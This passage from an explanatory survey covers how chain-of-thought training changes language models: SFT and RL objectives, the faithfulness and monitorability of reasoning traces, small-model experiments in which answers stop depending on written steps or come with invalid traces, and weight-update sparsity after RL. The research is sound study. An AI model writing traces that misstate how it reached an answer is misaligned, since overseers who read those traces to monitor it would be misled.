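# Reasoning knowledge in language model weights after chain-of-thought training: how far it can be inspected, edited and kept stable

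## What chain-of-thought training changes in a model

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers use a very large body of text and adjust the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

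Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights stay the same while people use the model. Activations are the temporary values the model computes while it processes a particular text. What a model has learned is therefore stored in its weights, but researchers mostly observe its effects in the activations.

Many models now write out some reasoning, called a trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Users first obtained traces by asking the model to go step by step. One reason traces help is that a single pass through the network has a fixed depth, however hard the problem. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that written steps get around this limit, because the model can write down a partial result, read it back as input and continue for as long as the problem requires. Chain-of-thought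 training is any training that teaches a model to reason in a trace, either by having it imitate traces or by rewarding it for the answers they lead to.

### Imitating traces and rewarding answers

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model imitates given texts. Each example holds a prompt x, a worked trace z and a final answer y, and training moves the weights so as to raise

log p(z, y | x) = Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

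where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the trace and the answer in order. This is the pretraining criterion again, on a special kind of text. It rewards the wording of the trace. A "therefore" counts as much as a digit, and an equally sound solution in other words earns nothing.

The traces may come from people or from a stronger model. Training on a stronger model's traces is called distillation. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek produced several smaller models this way from its reasoning model R1. The student model trains only on the teacher's text, so it could learn to write the same text through a different internal computation.

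Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no worked traces. The model writes its own, and a program checks the final answer against a known solution or runs the code against tests. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, set this objective beside the SFT one. Training now raises the expected reward,

E[R(y)], with z drawn from p(z | x) and y drawn from p(y | x, z),

where R(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The longer version of DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the mechanics. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, and the algorithm takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and the update makes the tokens of an attempt more or less likely accordingly. A penalty on KL divergence,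 a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of a reference copy, holds back drift. It is a light brake: the coefficient was 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

Trained with this method and no worked traces, the experimental model R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training rewarded the final answer, so it would reinforce any trace that ended correctly, including one with two mistakes that cancelled out.

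There are partial exceptions. R1-Zero was also rewarded for placing its reasoning between set markers, and R1 for the share of words in the target language, but both rewards concern the trace's form. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) first uses SFT to teach the model a fixed layout, so that a program can pick individual claims out of the trace, and then rewards the true ones during RL. This checks whether a claim about a chess position is true, but not whether the model used it. *Native Reasoning Models* proposes a scheme without a checker, which rewards a trace if the model gives the reference answer a higher probability with that trace than with an empty one. This comes closest to rewarding a trace that matters to the answer, though a trace that simply stated the answer would presumably score well too.

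The standard objectives reward the text of the trace (SFT) or the final answer (RL), but neither rewards a match between the trace and the model's internal computation. A match may still arise, since writing down useful partial results often helps the model answer correctly. It would be a by-product of training, though, so researchers have to check for it.

Developers usually combine the two routes. For R1, DeepSeek used SFT on thousands of traces in a readable, conversational style, then RL, then SFT on a larger set, then RL again. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts the larger set at about 800,000 examples. After the first SFT stage, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, below R1-Zero's 77.9%. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower score to the small size of the starting set. Whatever the cause, readable traces and correct answers are separate targets, and a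 model can improve on one while trailing on the other.

### Facts, procedures and timing in 7 × 26

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies 7 by 26 by writing that 7 × 2 = 14, so 7 × 20 = 140; that 7 × 6 = 42; and that 140 + 42 = 182. That 7 × 6 is 42 is a fact, which a model can hold as a single association. Splitting 26 into 20 and 6 and adding the two products is a procedure. Using that procedure here instead of another is a habit. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes alternatives, such as rounding and correcting, which would give 7 × 30 − 7 × 4 = 210 − 28 = 182. A model might hold the splitting rule in its weights but rarely use it unprompted.

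Researchers who study human knowledge make similar distinctions. *A New Approach for Knowledge Generation Using Active Inference* (2025) distinguishes declarative, procedural and conditional knowledge, where conditional knowledge guides a person in applying the other two. The distinction between procedure and timing is partly a convention. For example, the educational taxonomy that *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) adopts classes criteria for choosing among methods as procedural, but knowledge of which strategy tends to work in which situation as metacognitive. The distinction is important for language models because Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, found evidence that RL mainly teaches timing. "Reasoning knowledge" below means both procedures and timing.

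A model that learns a procedure has to store less than one that memorizes answers. To answer directly, a model needs, in effect, the whole table of one-digit by two-digit products, about 900 entries. With the splitting rule, it needs only the single-digit table, multiplication by ten and addition, and it can then solve 4 × 23 even if no such problem appeared in training.

A procedure is hard to isolate because a model can use it to answer many different questions. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimated which documents, out of 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text, most influenced particular answers from two models with 7 and 35 billion weights. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed between questions and often contained the answer. For three simple mathematical tasks, a given document tended to have a similar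 influence across different questions of the same task, and the top documents often demonstrated a method in formulae or code. Changing a procedure should therefore affect many answers at once, whereas changing a fact might affect only a few.

A model that multiplies correctly may not contain anything like the splitting rule. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models as acquiring knowledge and abstract skills together, in an entangled form, and links this to a reliance on surface-level heuristics instead of systematic procedures. The model may instead contain many partial rules in different places, each of which works for some numbers.

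A system can also keep knowledge outside its weights. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes factual memory from experiential memory, which improves problem solving. It treats where either kind is stored, in the system's parameters or as text, as a separate question.

### Inspecting, adjusting and keeping stable

Inspecting reasoning knowledge here means predicting a model's behaviour from its weights. An investigator studies the weights, usually along with the activations they produce on some sample prompts, and predicts what the model will do on prompts nobody has run yet. In the multiplication example, the investigator might name the components that carry the splitting rule and predict that, with those components switched off, the model will fail on 7 × 26 but still answer 7 × 6 correctly. Labelling some components "the arithmetic part" is not enough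 unless the label yields a prediction of this kind.

Adjusting a reasoning pattern means changing that pattern and nothing else. Suppose a developer wants the model to work out 7 × 26 by rounding and correcting (7 × 30 − 7 × 4) instead of splitting (7 × 20 + 7 × 6). The edit has generality if the model also uses the new method for 8 × 47 and for a word problem about seven boxes of 26 eggs. It has locality if the model's addition, times tables and French stay the same. An edit that affects only 7 × 26 is closer to changing a fact. Locality is difficult even in this small example, because the model also uses the addition involved in splitting for invoices and dates.

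Knowledge is stable if the model retains it after further training on something else. The natural test is to give the model the same problems before and after that training. Problems it used to get right and now gets wrong count as forgetting, and the reverse counts as backward transfer. An average score can hide both. Even with a perfect score, the model could be reaching the same answers by a different method, so anyone relying on an earlier map of the weights would have to recheck the map as well as the answers.

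### The basic tools

A circuit is a set of components and connections in the network that together carry out an identifiable task, such as adding a carried digit. Researchers look for circuits by switching parts of the network off, or by swapping activations between two prompts, and recording which changes make the network fail at the task.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations, such as whether they already contain the value 42. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

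A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can name. Venhoff and colleagues kept theirs unusually small, with 5 to 50 features, so that each would represent a broad type of reasoning step, such as verifying a result or backtracking.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. It does not change the weights, so the effect ends when they stop adding it.

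A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a small trainable addition to a model's frozen weights, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This limits the change to 16 independent directions, but the change can still affect more than one skill.

### Whether the answer came from the trace

After writing 140 and 42, the model writes 182. It may have added the two written numbers. It may also have produced 182 straight from "7 × 26", with the intermediate lines as decoration. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer, and the usual way to make it precise is to separate these two paths. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, count the process as faithful if the prompt influences the answer only through the trace:

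p(y | x, z) = p(y | z).

Once the trace is fixed, the prompt makes no further difference to the answer. An ordinary language model has no such restriction built in, since it conditions on both the prompt and the trace when it generates the answer.

Each path suggests an experiment. The first replaces the written 42 with 52 and lets the model finish. An answer of 192 suggests the path through the trace, and 182 suggests the direct one. The second leaves the trace unchanged and changes the prompt to 7 × 36. If the answer moves to 252, the prompt is acting directly. The causal literature calls these two measurements the controlled indirect effect and the controlled direct effect, respectively. Agreement between trace and answer doesn't show which path the model used because, as *Breaking the Chain* (2026) points out, a shortcut can produce the same result that the trace implies.

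The definition may be too strict. A model that detects the false 52, recomputes 7 × 6 and answers 182 counts as unfaithful, although most users would want it to do this. The word "through" is also a problem, because the activations at the trace's positions are computed with the prompt in context and can carry information from it that the visible words omit. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) planted hints at an answer in the prompt and estimated their direct effect on the model's answer and their indirect effect through the trace. In several settings the indirect effect was larger, even though the traces did not mention the hint. A trace can therefore affect the answer without fully describing how.

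Probes can also test whether a model has a partial result before writing it down. Kudo and colleagues trained probes on small arithmetic problems, and *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) re-tested their work. Before the trace began, the original probes read the intermediate value correctly 50.5% of the time and the final answer 17.9%, compared with 95 to 100% inside the trace. The re-test also found no evidence that the model had the intermediate value before the trace, though its swapping experiment was inconclusive at the positions it examined. The model therefore seems to solve problems of this size while writing the steps, but this may not hold for problems it has memorized.

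Faithfulness is easy to confuse with correctness. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79 and wrote the correct partial products, 558 and 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898 and gave 4,858 as its answer. That trace may be perfectly faithful even though it is wrong. Conversely, *FACT-E* (2026) notes that models often reach correct answers through flawed steps.

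A reasoning trace is legible if a person can read it. R1-Zero's traces sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added a language consistency reward when training R1. The reward made the traces easier to read but slightly reduced performance, and it gave no reason to think the traces were more faithful.

Finally, monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect a specified property of the model's behaviour, so it depends on both the property and the reader. A trace can be monitorable without being fully faithful. If a model reliably wrote "I remember this one" whenever it skipped the calculation, a reader could tell from that sentence that the model had skipped it, even if the sentence played no part in producing the answer 182.

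## Theory and experiments on small models

A model uses the same weights for many skills, so a training step that improves one skill can change others. A short calculation estimates the size of the effect.

### How a step on one task affects another

Let θ be the list of all the weights, and let Lᵢ(θ) be the loss on task i, a number that falls as the model gets better at the task. The gradient gᵢ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The simplest kind of training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, so the weights become θ − ηgᵢ, where η is the step size. The same step changes the loss on a second task j by about

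Lⱼ(θ − ηgᵢ) − Lⱼ(θ) ≈ −η(gᵢ · gⱼ).

For example, a model with two weights might have gradients gᵢ = (3, 1) and gⱼ = (−2, 1) and a learning rate η = 0.01. After a training step on task i, the loss on task i falls by 0.10, because the dot product of gᵢ with itself is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. The loss on task j rises by 0.05, because the dot product of gᵢ and gⱼ is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5. The step lowers both weights, which helps task i, but lowering the first weight harms task j more than lowering the second helps it.

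A developer can protect task j by removing the part of the step that harms it. In this example, the remaining direction is (1, 2), whose dot product with gⱼ is zero. The loss on j then stays roughly level, but the loss on i falls by only 0.05, half as much as before. To work out which part to remove, the developer needs gⱼ, which is computed from examples of task j. A model with billions of weights has far more harmless directions than this one, but nobody has a complete list of the skills to protect.

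The formula is an approximation for small steps. It leaves out the term ½η²gᵢᵀHⱼgᵢ, which depends on how sharply the loss on j curves, where Hⱼ is the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. This term adds only 0.0005 when the curvature along the step is 1, but at a curvature of 100 it adds 0.05, which doubles the damage. The gradients also change after every step, so the formula can't predict the result of a long training run from its starting point.

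Reasoning skills do not necessarily interfere with each other. The dot product can be positive, in which case practice on one skill improves another, or close to zero. Researchers have to measure it for each pair of skills.

### More features than dimensions

The activations at one point in a network are a fixed-length list of numbers, with 768 entries in several of the small models below. In 768 dimensions, at most 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular. If a model represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Representing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition.

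The smallest example puts three features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two directions is −0.5. When only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a network that sets negative values to zero recovers the right answer. When the first two are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. The scheme works well as long as features rarely occur together.

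Superposition makes it harder to edit one feature without affecting others. Suppose a developer wants to add an output u whenever the first feature is active, and does so by adding u times that feature's direction to a weight matrix. When the second feature is active instead, the edit unintentionally changes the output by −0.5u. Overlaps are smaller in larger spaces, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64. But if 100 other features are active at equal strength, with random overlaps, the unwanted changes add up to around 0.16u.

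A high-dimensional space provably has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than perpendicular ones. One hypothesis is that large language models use these extra directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Researchers have produced superposition in toy networks, and they use sparse autoencoders to try to separate the features in large ones, but nobody has an independent list of a large model's features to check the results against.

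### One behaviour, several mechanisms

Different weights can produce exactly the same outputs. If an engineer swaps two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, the network still computes the same function. In a common type of network, where each unit passes on positive values and sets negative ones to zero, the engineer can also double all the weights into a unit and halve all the weights out of it without changing the function. A weight therefore has no significance on its own, but this causes an investigator little trouble, because the computation is the same under a different labelling.

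A more serious difficulty is that two different computations can give the same output for every input. The splitting rule and the rounding rule give the same product for 7 × 26 and for any other pair of numbers, so if a model multiplies without writing out a reasoning trace, we cannot tell from its answers which rule it uses.

A model trained on written steps may not use them to reach its answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) gives a small example in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. The prompt is 2 × 9 − 19, the written step is 18 − 19 and the answer is 96. A model could compute the answer from the written step, from the prompt alone, or from a mixture of the two. If every training example is correct, all three methods get a perfect score.

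Altering the step shows whether the model relies on it or on the prompt, as with the false 52 in the multiplication example. If the step reads 20 − 19, a model that relies on it will answer 1, and a model that relies on the prompt will still answer 96. This test doesn't show how the network did the subtraction.

### What theory says traces contribute

Zhang and colleagues use multiplication to illustrate, not prove, that learning a procedure saves storage. They estimate that the memory needed grows quadratically with the number of digits without traces and stays roughly constant with them. A literal table of products would grow much faster than quadratically, becoming a hundred times larger with each digit added to both factors.

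Their theorems concern generalization and error. They treat a trace as a series of questions and answers. A "chain rule" produces each new question from what came before, and the model answers it. For 7 × 26, the last question is 140 + 42. They show that the model's expected error is at most the sum of two parts.

One part is the error the model would make on the last question if all the earlier steps were right. Traces reduce this error by turning an unfamiliar question into a familiar one. Training may never have included 7 × 26, but it probably included sums like 140 + 42. The closer the last questions are to the training data, the better the guarantee.

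The other part is the effect of an earlier mistake on later steps. Suppose the model writes that 7 × 2 is 15. It then multiplies by ten to get 150, adds 42 and answers 192 instead of 182. The addition is correct, but it starts from a wrong number, and multiplying by ten has turned an error of 1 into an error of 10.

Zhang and colleagues bound this cost using a factor that, in the simplest case, is

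α = 1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)ᴷ⁻²,

where K is the number of steps, φ measures how much the model's answer can shift when the question shifts slightly, and δ measures how much the next question can shift when earlier steps do. With 11 steps, the factor is about 2 if φδ is one half, 10 if it is 1, and 1,023 if it is 2. Long traces are therefore safe, mildly risky or hopeless in the worst case, depending on whether each step damps errors or magnifies them.

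These are worst-case results. The bound is tight, because Zhang and colleagues can construct a problem that reaches it, but the error on a typical problem may be much smaller. If the model or the chain rule is unstable enough, the error can be as large as the scoring allows, even when the model's answer to every question is almost right.

The theorems also assume a fixed number of steps and no randomness. Most importantly here, they assume that the chain rule is available when the model is tested. The chain rule is the procedure, so the theorems take for granted a large part of what "reasoning knowledge" means. They describe how much a procedure helps a model that already has one. Experiments are needed to find out how a model learns the procedure and where in the weights it ends up.

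### A circuit for two-step facts

In the experiments below, researchers trained small models on data they had constructed, so they knew every fact and trace the models had seen. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used an eight-layer model built like OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. The model learned single facts, such as which city is the capital of a country, and had to combine pairs of facts that share an entity, called the bridge.

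In one version of the training, the model wrote the bridge entity and then the final one, while in the control version it wrote only the final one. All the single facts appeared in training, but the researchers left 5% of them out of the training pairs and kept those for the hardest test.

With traces, the model reached near-perfect accuracy on new pairs of a familiar kind within about 4,000 training steps and improved substantially on pairs built from the reserved facts. Without traces, it mastered the familiar kind only after very long training, and it still failed on pairs built from the reserved facts after millions of steps.

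Yao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error, which grows as the test data move away from the training data. They use this to explain why models fail without traces. But a loose upper bound doesn't show that the true error is large, so the evidence for that failure comes from the experiment.

To find where the model worked out the bridge, they then converted the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token (a method called the logit lens). They also swapped in activations from altered prompts to see which activations the output depended on. For familiar pairs, the model trained with traces had the bridge by layer 3, and the control model had it by layer 5. For the reserved facts, the model trained with traces did not have the bridge until layer 5. Chain-of-thought training therefore moved the bridge to an earlier layer only for familiar pairs.

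Yao and colleagues suggest that reaching the intermediate result earlier leaves more layers for the second fact. That seems a weak explanation for the model with traces, because once it has written the bridge entity, it looks up the second fact in a new pass through all eight layers. In the second stage of the circuit they found, the model reads the written bridge entity and the second relation, and no longer depends on the original entity. The same weights do both lookups in turn, and a version with only two layers could also learn the task.

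This is close to what inspection is meant to achieve. The researchers could name the layer, the position and the information held there. But they had designed the task with exactly two steps and given each entity its own token, and they knew in advance which intermediate result to look for.

### When a model starts to use its steps

Wang and colleagues asked which of the possible mechanisms a model learns. They trained three-layer models, far smaller than GPT-2, on two million examples like 2 × 9 − 19. In some examples they replaced a number in the prompt with a random one, and in some they did the same to the written step, but they always kept the final answer correct. After training, they put a random number into the model's own written step and recorded how often the answer stayed the same.

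With clean data the answer nearly always changed, so the model was relying on the step, although the training score did not require it to. Wang and colleagues attribute this reliance to a tendency to learn simple rules, since computing the answer from the step takes one operation and computing it from the prompt takes two. They tested this explanation with prompts that needed three operations. As they expected, the model kept using its steps at noise levels that had previously made it stop.

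As the share of corrupted steps grew, the models kept relying on the steps up to a threshold, and then their reliance dropped sharply. The threshold was somewhat above the noise level of the prompts, so just below it the models still used the simpler rule even though the prompts were slightly more reliable.

The mechanism also changed during a single training run. With errors in 1% of prompts and 10% of steps, the model first computed its answers from the written steps. Later, it was almost completely uncertain when the prompt and a step conflicted. Finally, it computed answers from the prompt and ignored the steps. The training loss fell throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed that the steps were losing their influence on the answer. The timing of these changes varied with the random seed, so two runs on the same kind of data can have different mechanisms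 at the same point in training.

Wang and colleagues conclude that long training on traces may make a model's traces less faithful. This probably depends on the errors in the training traces. Ignoring the steps improved the score in their experiment because the steps were less reliable than the prompts. Traces for SFT can also contain unchecked mistakes, because a common way to produce them keeps any trace that ends in the right answer. Unlike in the experiment, though, real mistakes are not random numbers, and the answer to a hard problem is more than one operation away from the prompt. In a blog post about the study, Zhong proposes that low-noise traces may turn pattern-matching models into causal reasoners, but says he has not tested this beyond the synthetic experiments.

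*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) reports a change in the opposite direction. The researchers trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models on four tasks about 1,000 artificial entities, such as finding the tallest of three people or sorting them by height. As a control, they trained the same kind of model to give only the answer. They tested both kinds of model on entities that had appeared in single facts but never in a reasoning problem.

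Partway through training with traces, some of the models' correct answers came with incorrect traces. This was more common on harder versions of a task, and it went away later in training. Pengmei and colleagues interpret this as a phase in which the model has found a shortcut to the answer.

Guessing and scoring may explain some of the gap. A model that picks one of three names at random is right a third of the time, regardless of its trace. In the sorting task, the researchers gave partial credit for the answer alone but not for the answer and trace together, which produces a gap by itself. They also compared the trace with the correct one without altering it, so a closing gap shows that the model's text became consistent, but not that the answer came to depend on the trace.

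The two studies are therefore compatible. Pengmei and colleagues trained on correct traces, so writing the right steps never conflicted with giving the right answer. In the runs by Wang and colleagues where the steps lost their influence, the steps were wrong more often than the prompts were.

Traces greatly improved the accuracy of Pengmei and colleagues' models. With three items to sort, accuracy on the held-out entities was 92% with traces and 18% without. For two-step facts, it was 100% with traces and 0% without. The exception was a task in which the model had to find the one entity that met several conditions. With two conditions, it wrote correct intermediate results 93% of the time, but its final answer was right only 1% of the time. It could list the candidates for each condition but usually failed to find the name that the lists shared.

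### Correct answers from invalid traces

A program can check whether a trace is a valid derivation if the problems are formal enough. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) does this for iGSM, a set of artificial school-mathematics problems. A typical problem states how many manatees live in each salt marsh and how many organs each manatee has, adds some irrelevant facts, and asks for a total. All arithmetic is modulo 23. The checker tests whether the trace can be parsed, defines each quantity before using it, does the arithmetic correctly, and uses the right quantities in each step.

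A 12-layer model with 124 million weights was trained from scratch, using only valid traces with no unnecessary steps. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and the hardest test problems needed 23. On problems needing 15 operations, the model answered 98.8% correctly, and only 0.5% of its correct answers had invalid traces. On those needing 23, it answered 58.0% correctly, and 31.6% of its correct answers (750 of 2,376) had invalid traces. Training for twice as long made little difference.

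A reader could miss many of these faults, because 384 of the 750 invalid traces were well formed and contained no arithmetic error. Those traces used the wrong quantity or, in a few cases, defined one that was not in the problem.

The 31.6% includes many cases that give no evidence that the model reached the answer by some hidden route. In 234 of the 750 cases, the model used a wrong quantity that happened to have the same value as the right one, or a wrong step that gave the right result. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. Such coincidences are common because there are only 23 possible values. A further 352 traces could not be parsed, so the checker can't show how the model got those answers.

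A valid trace was still strong evidence of a correct answer. In the full counts at 23 operations, the answer was right in 94% of the cases with a valid trace (1,626 of 1,735) and in 32% of those with an invalid one (750 of 2,361). The reverse inference was weak, because 750 of the 2,376 correct answers came with invalid traces.

Puduppully and colleagues next scrambled the tokens in the first 10% of the sentences in each training trace, rounded up to whole sentences, into an unreadable block. The model learned to write such blocks, so none of its traces passed the checker. Its accuracy was 98.5% at 15 operations and 60.1% at 23, about the same as with clean traces. When they scrambled 30%, accuracy at 15 operations fell to 74.9%, still about three times the 24.7% of a model that had learned to answer without a trace.

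The scrambled block changes only the order of the names and numbers, and the sentences after it are intact. A model might extract what it needs from the block, or it might work out the easy first steps internally. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that a trace can help even when it fails every check.

### Traces from the wrong problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) gave each training problem the trace of a different problem, a larger change than scrambling its own trace. Their models had about 380 million weights and learned from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The correct traces were logs of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. The researchers trained one control model on correct traces and another on solutions alone.

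Puduppully and colleagues repeated the swap with their mathematics problems, and the results differ sharply. The maze figures are for models trained and tested on mazes without loops.

| Training data | Mazes: correct paths (Valmeekam and colleagues) | Mathematics, up to 15 operations (Puduppully and colleagues) | Mathematics, exactly 15 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
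| Traces from other problems | 83.3% | 81.7% | 19.9% |
| No traces | 10.0% | 87.6% | 24.7% |

In the mazes, irrelevant traces were as good as correct ones and far better than none. In a second kind of maze, which allowed loops, irrelevant traces were much better than correct ones (89.1% against 56.2%). In the mathematics problems, they were slightly worse than no trace. The 81.7% is high only because most problems in that column are short enough to solve without a trace.

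Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the longer mathematics problems need more sequential operations than a model can perform in one pass, so another problem's intermediate results are useless. Finding a path through a maze may take fewer sequential operations. That would explain the difference, but not why irrelevant traces help so much with mazes. The extra tokens might let the model do more computation, or it might learn general facts about grids from the traces, such as which cells are neighbours. Valmeekam and colleagues did not separate these possibilities.

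Even the maze model trained on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones. Among its correct paths on familiar mazes, 97.7% had a valid trace. In a separate test with less training data and longer searches than any in training, the share was 51.8%. Even a single illegal move in a log of several thousand tokens makes the whole trace invalid.

Valmeekam and colleagues then applied the kind of RL DeepSeek used for R1. In the model trained on correct traces of mazes with loops, RL raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered the share of correct paths with a valid trace from 81.1% to 43.4%. For mazes without loops, validity stayed near 98%. RL therefore does not always damage traces, but higher accuracy is not evidence that the traces have improved.

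### Habits that look like planning

Earlier researchers noticed that models trained on iGSM calculate only the quantities a question requires, and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues tested whether this behavior came from the training data instead. They trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem. At 15 operations, 40.2% of the traces it generated had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the standard model.

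They also kept a problem's text the same but asked about a different quantity. In training, the questions were always about the final quantity, the one on which nothing else depends. When asked about an earlier quantity, the standard model sometimes kept calculating towards the final one. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities it calculated were on the path to the final quantity.

Unnecessary steps were still uncommon after the change of question. In the ordinary setting at 20 operations, they appeared in 3.7% of the correctly answered problems, up from 0.4%. The model mostly adjusted to the new question, so the test doesn't rule out selection. But it shows that the old habit was also present and that the usual questions could never have revealed it. This is a practical reason to vary the question in ways that training did not when inspecting reasoning knowledge.

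### Useful computation behind an invalid trace

Puduppully and colleagues caution that an invalid trace in their results does not rule out useful computation, and that they did not measure whether the traces were faithful. The checker compares the text with a correct derivation but does not examine the activations, which may contain the right value even when the model writes the wrong name.

*State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating the tokens of a trace as stored state that carries a computation from one forward pass to the next, regardless of what they mean in English. On this view, an unreadable block could hold exactly what the model needs. This is a proposal about how to interpret traces, and the tokens' ordinary meaning may still match their role in many cases.

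*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) gives some support to the idea that a reasoning trace stores intermediate results. Removing everything except numbers and symbols from the traces had little effect on performance. The researchers also replaced written numbers with special tokens that each stood for a complete number. This worked better than the ordinary trace for multiplying two five-digit numbers, but worse on problems with larger intermediate numbers, so the form in which results are stored does matter at some point.

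It is uncertain how much of these findings carries over to large pretrained models. The small models were trained only on mazes or made-up facts, so a word like "create" had no meaning for them beyond its place in a log. A pretrained model has already learned from ordinary text how such words relate to each other, so the words in its traces could stay closer to their usual meanings. It also has many skills that could interfere with one another or provide shortcuts. Most of these experiments used imitation alone, while developers of reasoning models also use RL.

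There is a little evidence from a larger model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a pretrained model with about 8 billion weights, on the maze data with correct traces, swapped traces and no traces. They report results largely consistent with those from the small models, but caution that the Qwen3 results are harder to interpret because the model's pretraining data are unknown.

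## Comparisons of models before and after chain-of-thought training

Researchers often have two copies of a large pretrained model, one from just before its chain-of-thought training and one from just after. Whatever the training taught must lie in the difference between them. For each weight matrix W, that difference is the update

ΔW = W(after) − W(before).

Researchers can subtract the model's weights before chain-of-thought training from its weights after training to get the change, ΔW. They can then count the nonzero entries of ΔW, measure its size, or add part of it to the earlier model and see how much of the improvement that part reproduces.

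### Sparsity and rank

A matrix is sparse if most of its entries are zero. Its rank is the number of independent directions it contains. In a rank-1 matrix, every row is a multiple of the same row. Here are two possible updates to a 4 by 4 matrix, in thousandths:

```
A:   1  1  1  1        B:  10  0  0  0
     1  1  1  1             0  1  0  0
     1  1  1  1             0  0  1  0
     1  1  1  1             0  0  0  1
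```

Update A is not sparse, since it changes all 16 weights, but its rank is only 1 because its rows are identical. Update B changes only 4 of the 16 weights, but no row is a linear combination of the others, so it has the maximum rank of 4.

B is also close to a rank-1 matrix. Keeping the 10 and dropping the three 1s preserves 97% of the sum of its squared entries (100 out of 103). An update can therefore be sparse and have full rank, yet still be close to rank 1.

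### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that RL leaves most weights unchanged, even when training can change all of them. Balashov (2025) makes the same claim in a later preprint, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*. He reports that RL changed 5 to 30% of the weights, spread over almost all layers, and that the rank of the updates was above 99% of the maximum. Two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Training only the changed weights gave about the same performance as training all of them.

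Balashov's figures warrant some caution. His preprint gives the full name of GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, as "Gated PPO", when it is group relative policy optimization. Much of his evidence also comes from models tuned on human preferences rather than trained to reason.

Rounding is a bigger problem for the claim. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. The nearest numbers to 0.02 in this format are about 0.00012 away, so a change of less than half that leaves the stored weight the same. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that RL gradients are dense, meaning that they are nonzero for nearly every weight. At a typical learning rate of about 0.000003, most of the resulting changes are too small to alter the rounded weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared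 a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model immediately before and after RL updates. The sparsity of the weight changes was weak in a 32-bit format, strong in 16-bit formats and strongest in an 8-bit one.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 36 to 92% of stored weights were unchanged after RL at ordinary learning rates, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% after SFT. For two models trained from the same 14-billion-weight Qwen3 base, 68.3% were unchanged after RL and 18.8% after SFT. When they raised the learning rate so that more changes would survive rounding, most of this sparsity disappeared. Developers tend to use smaller learning rates for RL, which probably explains some of the difference between RL and SFT.

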